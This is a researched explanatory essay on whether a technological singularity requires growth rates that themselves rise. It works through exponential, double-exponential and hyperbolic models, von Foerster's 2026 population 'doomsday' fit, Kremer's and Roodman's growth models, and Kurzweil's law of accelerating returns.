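# Whether a technological singularity requires growth rates that themselves accelerate

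## How growth can accelerate, and what "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology, in most versions artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast or becomes so capable that human life stops following its familiar course. Writers have used the word in this sense since the 1950s. They took it from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. In the simplest case, the function grows without limit, as 1/(T − t) does when the time t approaches the date T.

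Much of the argument about the technological singularity comes from confusing its two meanings. Many things grow by a fairly steady percentage each year. Such growth can reach enormous values, but it has no breaking point, because each decade looks like the last on a larger scale. Anyone who expects a break needs a further assumption, usually that the percentage itself keeps rising. Whether a singularity requires this depends on which kind of singularity one means and on exactly how the percentage rises.

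### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, such as 5% a year. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. Under exponential growth, both stay constant. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gives some everyday examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A bank account that pays 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, implies growth of roughly 60% a year. These examples grow at very different speeds, but they all follow the same curve if time is measured in doublings instead of years.

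"Accelerate" can mean that the amount added each year rises or that the percentage growth rate rises. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense. At a constant 5% a year, for example, the amount added rises because the total does. The claim that the growth rate itself rises is much stronger, and it comes in more than one version.

### Three shapes of growth

Take a quantity A that starts at 1 and grows at first by 5% a year, compounding continuously.

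If the growth rate stays at 5%, growth is exponential and A(t) = e^(0.05t). The doubling time is 13.9 years, for ever.

If the growth rate instead doubles every ten years, reaching 10% at year 10 and 20% at year 20, then the rate grows exponentially and A grows double-exponentially: A(t) = exp[0.72 × (2^(t/10) − 1)], where 0.72 ≈ 0.05 × 10 / ln 2.

In the third shape, the growth rate is always 5% times the current value of A, so dA/dt = 0.05A². The solution is the hyperbola A(t) = 20/(20 − t), whose denominator reaches zero at year 20.

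| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 7.18 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 8.71 | infinite |

For the first ten years, the double-exponential and hyperbolic curves are almost the same. The double-exponential is slightly ahead, and at year 10 both have a growth rate of exactly 10%. At year 20, the double-exponential curve is at 8.7, while the hyperbolic curve has no finite value.

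This follows from the doubling times. The hyperbola takes 10 years to double the first time, then 5, then 2.5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Those times add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 20. The double-exponential curve takes 9.7 years, then 5.8, 4.1 and 3.2. These times also shrink, but they do so the way 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 do, and their sum grows without limit. Only finitely many doublings happen by any given date, so the curve's value is always finite, though it becomes extreme (about 50,000 by year 40).

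So an exponentially rising growth rate is not enough for a literal singularity, meaning a date at which the model gives an infinite value. That takes a growth rate which itself becomes infinite at a finite date. (Even this can fall short. A growth rate of 1/√(T − t) is infinite at T, but it spends so little time at high values that the quantity stays finite.)

Exponential and hyperbolic growth both belong to the family dA/dt = kA^p, which most models of self-reinforcing growth use in some form. The exponent p measures how strongly the current level of A feeds back into its own growth, and k sets the overall speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, shows that growth is linear when p = 0, quadratic when p = 1/2, and exponential when p = 1. For every p above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call the exponential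 case a knife-edge because even a slight change in p produces a different kind of growth.

However, growth with p slightly above 1 can stay close to exponential for a long time. With the same starting value and the same initial 5% growth rate, a curve with p = 1.1 takes 200 years to reach infinity. At year 20 it stands at 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential, a difference nobody could detect in noisy data.

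The power-law family also leaves out some kinds of growth, such as double-exponential growth. This growth is superexponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, but no single value of p produces it. A feedback loop in which dA/dt is proportional to A log A would. Someone who fits only the power-law family will therefore find that all superexponential growth ends in a singularity, because the formula allows no other kind of superexponential growth.

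### What different authors mean by the word

The earliest known use is in a 1958 memorial article by Stanislaw Ulam. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* recalls a conversation between the two mathematicians about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam gave no formula. In mathematics, a function behaves more wildly near an essential singularity than near the point where a hyperbola goes to infinity, so the two were probably borrowing the word rather than hinting at a particular curve. "Ever accelerating" could mean that the percentage growth rate was rising, or only that the amount of progress each year was. A singularity in Ulam's sense could follow steady exponential growth, if some level of technology made the old way of life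 impossible.

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described the mechanism that most later accounts of a singularity rely on. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

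Good's argument doesn't specify a growth rate. It treats human intelligence as fixed, so machines that improved by a constant 5% per generation would eventually surpass humans by any given margin. But the argument fails if the improvements shrink too quickly. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10% better, which designs one 5% better, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The premise that each machine designs an "even better" one is therefore too weak to imply an "explosion". A constant proportional gain would be enough, and a rising growth rate is needed only if the explosion also has to be quick.

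In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected technology to produce minds of greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". That is a rising growth rate, even though Vinge describes the result as an "exponential runaway". But he defines the singularity as the point at which people must discard their old models because a new reality rules, rather than by the rising growth rate. He says that superhumanity is its essence. In his view, technical progress without superhuman minds would only give people a glut of riches that they never properly absorbed.

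Superhuman machine intelligence can arrive without a rising growth rate. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a model he calls linear takeover, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence is constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and increases by the same amount every year. People notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it, so machines would seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly pass through the narrow human range and exceed it. The growth rate falls the whole time, because a constant yearly increase is a shrinking share of a growing total.

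The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the word "singularity", holds that the rate of exponential growth in technology itself grows exponentially, which is double-exponential growth. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, the mathematical part of his 2005 book, he acknowledges that an equation of the type dW/dt = W^a, where W is the world's knowledge and a is greater than 1, leads to a mathematical singularity. He does not use this equation, writing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and that the trends so far fit a double exponential. His model therefore has no mathematical singularity. He uses the word for the date at which the curve has risen far enough to transform human life. A rising growth rate brings that date closer, but growth at a constant exponential rate would eventually reach the same level.

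Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school, Kurzweil's, holds that technological change feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which allow fairly precise predictions. The Event Horizon school, Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than people imagine. Its strong claim is that the future will be absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that minds that improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction until it hits physical limits. Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law smoothly to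 2099 is predicting what the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that superhuman designers would work no faster than human ones.

Of the three strong claims, only the chain reaction comes close to requiring a rising growth rate, and even it does not strictly require one. In a chain reaction, each event triggers more than one further event on average. If that average and the time between generations stay fixed, growth is very fast but still exponential, at a constant rate. Yudkowsky adds that progress moves from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors. This is a single large jump in the growth rate, after which the rate might be steady.

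Sandberg lists nine senses of "singularity", including accelerating change and the emergence of superintelligence. The last, "infinite progress", is the literal singularity, and he remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. The possible exception he gives is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of a collapsing universe that processes infinite information before its end. In another sense, technology follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and the singularity is the midpoint, when change is fastest in absolute terms. This sense requires the percentage growth rate to fall, as it does all the way along a logistic curve.

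### The declarations of 2026

These differences in meaning caused practical problems in 2026, when the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had come or was close. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ended a product presentation by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He later explained that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who had been making the same argument since January according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), wrote that month, "We are in the Singularity."

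None of these remarks contains a growth rate. Altman had come closer to one a year before. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) describes a singularity that "happens bit by bit" along one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is a fair description of an exponential, and it implies that no point on the curve is special. But he also predicts that the rate of technological progress will keep accelerating, and he considers AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Ten years of research in one month is a 120-fold speed-up. If that speed-up carried over to progress in general, the curve would bend sharply upward and no longer be one smooth exponential. Altman may only have meant that the yearly amount of progress will keep rising, in which case the two passages agree and the singularity he describes does not require the growth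 rate to rise.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with Kurzweil's version, in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity in an unmistakable break. On Altman's version, people remain in control and daily life still seems normal while the change is already under way, so every new AI capability can count as a sign of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison to falling into a black hole, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, makes the difficulty worse, because the traveller glides over the event horizon, past which there is no return, and everything seems the same as before.

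In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions himself and argued that none had been met. Technology had not grown beyond human control, because people could still shut the systems off. Humans had not merged with AI through brain–computer interfaces, a definition he took from an interview with Kurzweil. The future had not become impossible to foresee. Good's definition requires machines that surpass every human at everything, and none existed.

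That last verdict depends on a count of what AI could do in July 2026, and such counts go out of date within months. The complaint about definitions is stronger. If "the singularity" means the present era, the statement that it has begun cannot be false, and no measurement of growth could be evidence for or against it. Axios used a more testable meaning, the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and reported that the industry had not yet fully reached that point because people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

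### Felten's argument and the reply to it

Eight years earlier, in the first post for CITP making his case against the singularity, Felten considered a literal singularity, in which machine intelligence would grow faster than any exponential and its doubling time would shrink to zero. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that. He wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially, and that even ordinary superexponential growth does not produce a literal singularity. The second point is right, as the double-exponential curve shows.

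In a second post for CITP, Felten argues that exponential growth does not imply an explosion. A savings account at 1% grows exponentially without ever producing a sudden "wealth explosion", and a higher rate does not obviously change this. Under Moore's law, computing has improved something like ten-billion-fold in about fifty years. Felten judges that this was a big deal but did not change the nature of human existence, because each further doubling of computing power adds less of what people want. In AI, he points to chess programs, whose ratings rose along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like playing better chess, Good's loop speeds up growth very little. Felten supposes that intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and finds that after a time T it has grown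 roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because it depends largely on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale that Felten uses, a player rated 100 points above an opponent expects to score 64%, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A straight line in Elo is therefore an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same ambiguity affects every claim about growth in "intelligence", which has no agreed unit. Taking the logarithm turns a double exponential into a plain exponential, and an exponential into a straight line. A literal singularity survives this change of scale, since the logarithm of a hyperbola still goes to infinity on the same date. Felten's general point about diminishing returns still holds and amounts to saying that p may well be less than 1,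 but whether that is true for AI research has to be measured.

The first post argues that the growth rate will not become infinite, but the second begins by treating all faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out and discusses only constant rates. Growth rates can rise a great deal without becoming infinite, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments under the first post. Over the long run, he pointed out, human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and most measures of output have the same history, although economic growth has been roughly exponential since 1950. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot increase indefinitely. He saw the open question as whether they can still reach 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would call a singularity.

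The same reply applies to objections to the hyperbola itself. Some economists have treated an infinite value as enough to disqualify a model. Sandberg cites a paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who accept a description of the growth of knowledge only if knowledge stays finite at every future date and does not vanish at a finite date in the past. Within the family dA/dt = kA^p, only p = 1, exact exponential growth, meets both conditions. Sandberg considers this restriction unwarranted, because nobody has to believe that a highly simplified model holds for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as limits of the theories rather than reasons to discard them. Exponential growth, which people still use to model bank accounts and bacteria, would fail a similarly strict test. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume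 of space a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and any growth that depends on physical resources must eventually slow to roughly that pace.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a hyperbola may be accurate for only a short time but over a very large range of values. In the worked example, A rises from 20 to 2,000 between year 19 and a few days before year 20. If the real process had a ceiling at 10,000, the hyperbola could describe nearly the whole climb well and be badly wrong only in the last few days.

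But a modeller who gives up the infinity must also give up T as the date of any particular event. T is then only the latest time by which some factor missing from the model must have taken over, and the model doesn't show what that factor is or how long before T it will start to matter. The case for a hyperbola then rests on how well it fits the data so far, compared with other curves that also bend upward. That comparison can be hard to make, because after ten years the hyperbola in the example had reached 2.00 and the closest alternative, which never becomes infinite, had reached 2.06.

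## The world population curve that pointed to November 2026

Human population is the clearest known case of a growth rate that kept rising for a very long time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

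The predicted day, 13 November 2026, has now passed. World population was about 8.3 billion and growing by 0.83% a year, according to the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). The choice of day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. But the curve behind it fitted past population growth well, and it also forecast growth well for about three decades.

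### Fitting the hyperbola

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as their numbers rise, and the total levels off along an S-shaped logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. A large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature, so a bigger population might live better and grow faster.

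They turned this into an equation by letting the growth rate rise as a power of the population N, so that dN/dt is proportional to N^(1 + 1/k). This belongs to the power-law family dA/dt = kA^p, with a feedback exponent p of 1 + 1/k (the two k's are unrelated). They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded any that seemed merely to copy another, and found the constants by least squares. The result was:

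N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. The margin of error on that date was 5.5 years either way. The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

The fitted value of k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, which makes p about 2.01. This exponent was an empirical finding, and it was within 1% of the simple case in which doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The infinity, however, was built into the chosen formula.

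| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate on the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.23 | 53% |

(The formula's values are for 1 January and the UN's are for 1 July. This matters only in the last row, where another half-year would add about 35 billion people.)

The formula's estimate was 8% too low in 1960 and 12% too low in 1975. Population was still above the estimate in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The estimate was 12% too high by 2000, and by 2025 it was nearly twelve times the actual population.

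The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts its peak at 2.1% a year in 1968, and it has since more than halved. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s. He told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". In 1968 the formula required a growth rate of only 1.7%. The required rate overtook the real one in the mid-1970s, and the gap then widened. But population was already far enough above the curve to stay there for another twenty years, so anyone who checked only the total in the early 1990s would have thought the forecast was holding up.

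### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues made a suggestion about coalitions but offered no economic model. Three decades later, the economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combined two old ideas, that the level of technology limits population and that population drives technology.

Suppose that N people work a fixed amount of land with technology A. Output is A × N^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is then A × N^(α−1), which falls as N rises. Kremer assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income is above some basic level and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version it adjusts at once, so income never leaves that level and every improvement in technology turns into more people. The arithmetic gives

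growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α).

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

The other half of the model concerns ideas. Inventing a plough costs the same whether ten people or ten million will use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So the growth rate of A is g × N, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting this into the first equation gives

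growth rate of N = g × N / (1 − α).

The relative growth rate of population, N, is proportional to N. Multiplying both sides by N gives dN/dt proportional to N², the p = 2 case, so population follows a hyperbola. This requires feedback in both directions between population and technology. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially. Technology would also grow exponentially if population stayed fixed while ideas accumulated.

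Kremer also considered what happens if ideas get harder to find. In an extreme case, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population's growth rate is then proportional to roughly the two-thirds power of its size. This feedback is weaker, but p is still about 1.67, so growth remains hyperbolic.

To test the prediction, Kremer assembled population estimates going back to one million BC and regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The slope implies a hyperbola with a constant of about 191 billion, close to von Foerster's 179 billion. The constant is less certain than that agreement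 suggests, because the slope roughly doubled when Kremer used eleven evenly spaced observations.

A good fit cannot show that population caused the technology. Kremer found that a model in which technology accelerates without any help from population could produce the same population curve. He rejected that model because it implies that when technology doubled, as it did after the Second World War, it would have started growing eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened.

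His other test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off several populations from one another for thousands of years. If more people produce more ideas, the places with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced faster. As expected, by 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. There are only five cases, and the places also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. Still, a model in which technology advances independently of population would not predict this order.

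Ashraf and Galor (2011) provided separate support for the Malthusian half of the loop in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. They compared countries before industrialisation and found that better land and technology had produced denser populations but not noticeably richer ones.

### Why births stopped following ideas

The hyperbola could not have continued even if nobody had wanted fewer children. Under von Foerster's formula, the population would have been growing at 53% a year in 2025. Even with no deaths, that would require more than one birth a year for every woman and girl. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, explains in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung (*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*) that the fast growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among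 children. Once few children died, further declines in child mortality could add little growth.

In fact, births fell, and Kremer's fuller model explains the timing. In this model, population takes time to respond to income. While technology improves slowly, births keep up and income stays low. But technology improves faster as population grows, and eventually births cannot keep pace, so income per person starts to rise. At first this makes population grow even faster. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, and Kremer lists several explanations from other economists: parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, parents invest more in education, and the relative value of women's time increases. The population growth rate then falls while technology is still improving quickly. Demographers call this change from high to low birth and death rates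 the demographic transition.

On this account, the loop ended because of its own acceleration, not a shortage of food or land. The population grew until people were producing ideas fast enough to become rich, and rich people did not use the extra output to have more children.

*What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* (Scientific American) reports that in Mexico, for example, the average woman could expect to have seven children in 1970 and 1.6 in 2023. The UN (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, perhaps by taxing families with more than two children. The birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026),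 and most of the fall happened without such a tax. Ediev observes that in surveys people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

### Roodman's model of world output

The population curve's failure does not rule out a similar curve for economic output, which grows through higher incomes as well as more people. In a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman therefore modelled gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought GWP reflected humanity's capacity to innovate better than population did.

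His main series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, calculated as 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 each. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He fitted a version of the power-law equation with random shocks added, so that the model could simulate events such as plagues and lucky inventions and carry their effects forward. He hoped that the randomness would make an infinite value possible but not inevitable.

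Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. The real series ran mainly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these. Half the simulated histories exploded to infinity by 1527. When he instead started from the GWP of 2019, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Even with randomness in the model, the chance that no explosion would ever happen was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

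Roodman also refitted the model to the data before each date and checked how well it predicted the next value. The errors would be scattered evenly if the model were right, but GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four values since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution was a bigger jump than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

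The recent misses weaken the forecast more than the earlier ones. The fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of more than 10% a year from 2019. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing at less than 4% a year. The tiny probability of no explosion is therefore misleading, because it depends on the equation being correct, and the model's errors give reason to doubt that.

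Roodman does not believe in the infinity either. Inventions take time to spread, he notes, whereas his equations treat progress as infinitely many steps, each adopted everywhere at once. A realistic version could produce enormous values but not infinite ones. He also tried models with several inputs, such as labour, capital and technology, each of which grows when people reinvest output in it. These too tended to explode. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he takes all this as evidence that the world economy tends over the long run towards instability rather than the steady growth industrial countries have had for about a century. He adds that if the long-run pattern continues, AI is the most plausible way for it to happen.

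### How good are the ancient numbers?

All of these fits use figures that nobody recorded at the time. Kremer and Roodman rely heavily on the historical atlas of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early figures, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used estimates by Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) complains that Deevey cited no sources for these estimates and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal.

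Ancient output is even less certain. DeLong (1998), who produced one widely used series, had no direct figures for income before 1820 and estimated them in two ways. One method assumed a constant relationship between income and population growth, so its output series partly derives from the population series and cannot provide independent evidence that output accelerated. The two methods gave similar totals, but DeLong warns in notes on the estimates at Equitable Growth that agreement with other authorities does not make them correct.

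Kremer argued that random errors should have hidden the pattern he found. If a historian underestimates the population in one period, growth to the next looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what his model predicts. He also saw no sign that McEvedy and Jones had built acceleration into their figures. They seem to have imagined population rising after each great technological change and then levelling off.

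This is a good reply to the charge that the acceleration is an artefact, but it does not show that the acceleration was smooth. In Kremer's table, population rises from 7 million in 4000 BC to 265 million in AD 1000, a 38-fold increase. A growth rate proportional to population would also have risen 38-fold, but the actual rate fell from 0.07% a year at the start of that period to an average of about 0.04% over the first millennium AD. These five thousand years have little effect on the regression, because their growth rates are tiny next to those of the twentieth century, which largely determine the slope.

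Yakovenko, a physicist, reached a similar conclusion by plotting the reciprocal of population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. With data up to 2023, he found roughly exponential growth until 3000 BCE, then slow superexponential growth until about 1700. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 fits the data only from 1700 to 2000. He attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. If the earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

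The population record supports a weaker claim than the one von Foerster and his colleagues made. Population grew far faster after farming began than before it, and far faster again after 1700, so no single exponential fits the whole history. It is much less clear whether one continuous feedback produced the whole rise. Hanson reads the same history as a series of separate steps, each with its own steady growth rate.

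### Replacing the missing link

Even on the weaker claim, superexponential growth was real, lasted for thousands of years with interruptions, and had a plausible mechanism. It still ended within about a decade of the 1960 paper, when higher output stopped producing more people. Population was then growing faster than ever before, and the 24 estimates could not have shown that parents would soon want smaller families.

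In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander (2019) draws a different lesson from the same events. He argues that the industrial revolution let people turn money into machines, but not into the researchers who produce ideas. If AI systems can do research, money can buy researchers again.

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that labour was "accumulable" for most of the last 10,000 years, meaning that more output led to more workers. The demographic transition ended that, which could explain why income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate. If AI could replace human workers, society could use its output to build more AI workers, and growth could accelerate again.

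A simplified model shows how closely this resembles Kremer's loop. Let R be the number of AI workers and A the level of technology. Suppose the economy produces A × R and spends a fixed share of it on more AI workers, so that dR/dt is proportional to A × R. Suppose also that, as in Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R, so that dA/dt is proportional to A × R. The two quantities then rise in step, and each eventually grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is the population hyperbola with p = 2.

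The new link would avoid both problems that stopped the old one. Copying software takes far less time than raising a child, and AI workers have no equivalent of people having fewer children as they get richer. But if some essential part of research or production still requires people, their numbers will hold back the rest. This simple version also leaves out the chips and electricity that AI workers need, and p can drop to 1 or below if ideas become hard enough to find.

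According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's summary of his recent article in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall thinks von Foerster's mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. He gives the same warning about AI, where current progress could be real and have large consequences without accelerating endlessly. He also applies it to people who extrapolate today's falling birth rates to human extinction.

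## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that every evolutionary process accelerates, from the first cells to computers. In his account, each stage of evolution uses the methods that the previous stage produced, so progress grows exponentially. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it. Kurzweil argued that this adds a further level of growth, which makes the whole process double-exponential.

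Kurzweil's best-known forecast doesn't require the growth rate itself to rise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000, because the pace doubles every decade. Adding up the ten decades gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. When yearly progress doubles every ten years, total progress grows exponentially at a constant rate of about 7% a year.

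Kurzweil also wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the twenty after that only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Michael Bess continues the halving for fifteen rounds, about 27 years, until a century's worth of change fits into roughly eight hours, which he calls absurd. Endless halving does lead to a literal singularity, in 2028, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28 years. But Kurzweil was claiming that the pace doubles every decade, which doesn't halve the times. Successive blocks of twenty years' progress would then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit, so there is no final date. Kurzweil's two figures are close to the first two in either pattern.

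### Computing per dollar

The evidence for a rising growth rate comes mainly from computers. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

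*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to his book, fits a formula to these data:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Under this formula, the growth rate of S rises 3.4-fold each century, so the rate doubles about every 57 years. The doubling time of S falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about 11 months in 2025. S reaches 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of one human brain, around 2023, and 10²⁶, his estimate for all human brains together, around 2049.

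Apparent acceleration over a century might also come from a single increase in the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* cites a series in which the performance per dollar of ordinary processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, a steady doubling time of about 2.3 years. If growth was slower before 1940 and steady afterwards, one smooth curve fitted to the whole century would still suggest acceleration.

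### How spending bends the curve

The appendix derives the double exponential in a few steps. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power a dollar buys. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. Better computers help people to learn faster, so dW/dt = c₂V. Putting these together gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W,

which is exponential growth at the constant rate c₁c₂ (the case p = 1).

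Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing people buy, N × V, instead of the power of a single machine. The equation becomes

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W,

and its solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)], a double exponential. The growth rate of knowledge rises exactly as fast as spending does. If spending doubles, the growth rate doubles.

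Kurzweil's model fits his own data badly. In his formula, the growth rate of computing per dollar doubles every 57 years, which would require spending on computation to have grown by only 1.2% a year. He put that spending at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. At 1.2% growth, people would already have been spending about $300 billion a year in 1905, when they had only mechanical calculators and tabulating machines. Actual spending must have grown far faster, and the growth rate of computing per dollar rose far less than the model implies. The most likely explanation is that each improvement took more effort than the last, which the model leaves out.

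The equations also leave out part of the mechanism that Kurzweil describes in words. He says that people spend more on computing because it has become better value, but in the model spending depends only on the date. If spending instead responded to value, with N proportional to V^s for some positive s, then dW/dt would be proportional to W^(1+s) and W would grow hyperbolically. Taken literally, Kurzweil's verbal account therefore implies the kind of singularity that he says he doesn't believe in.

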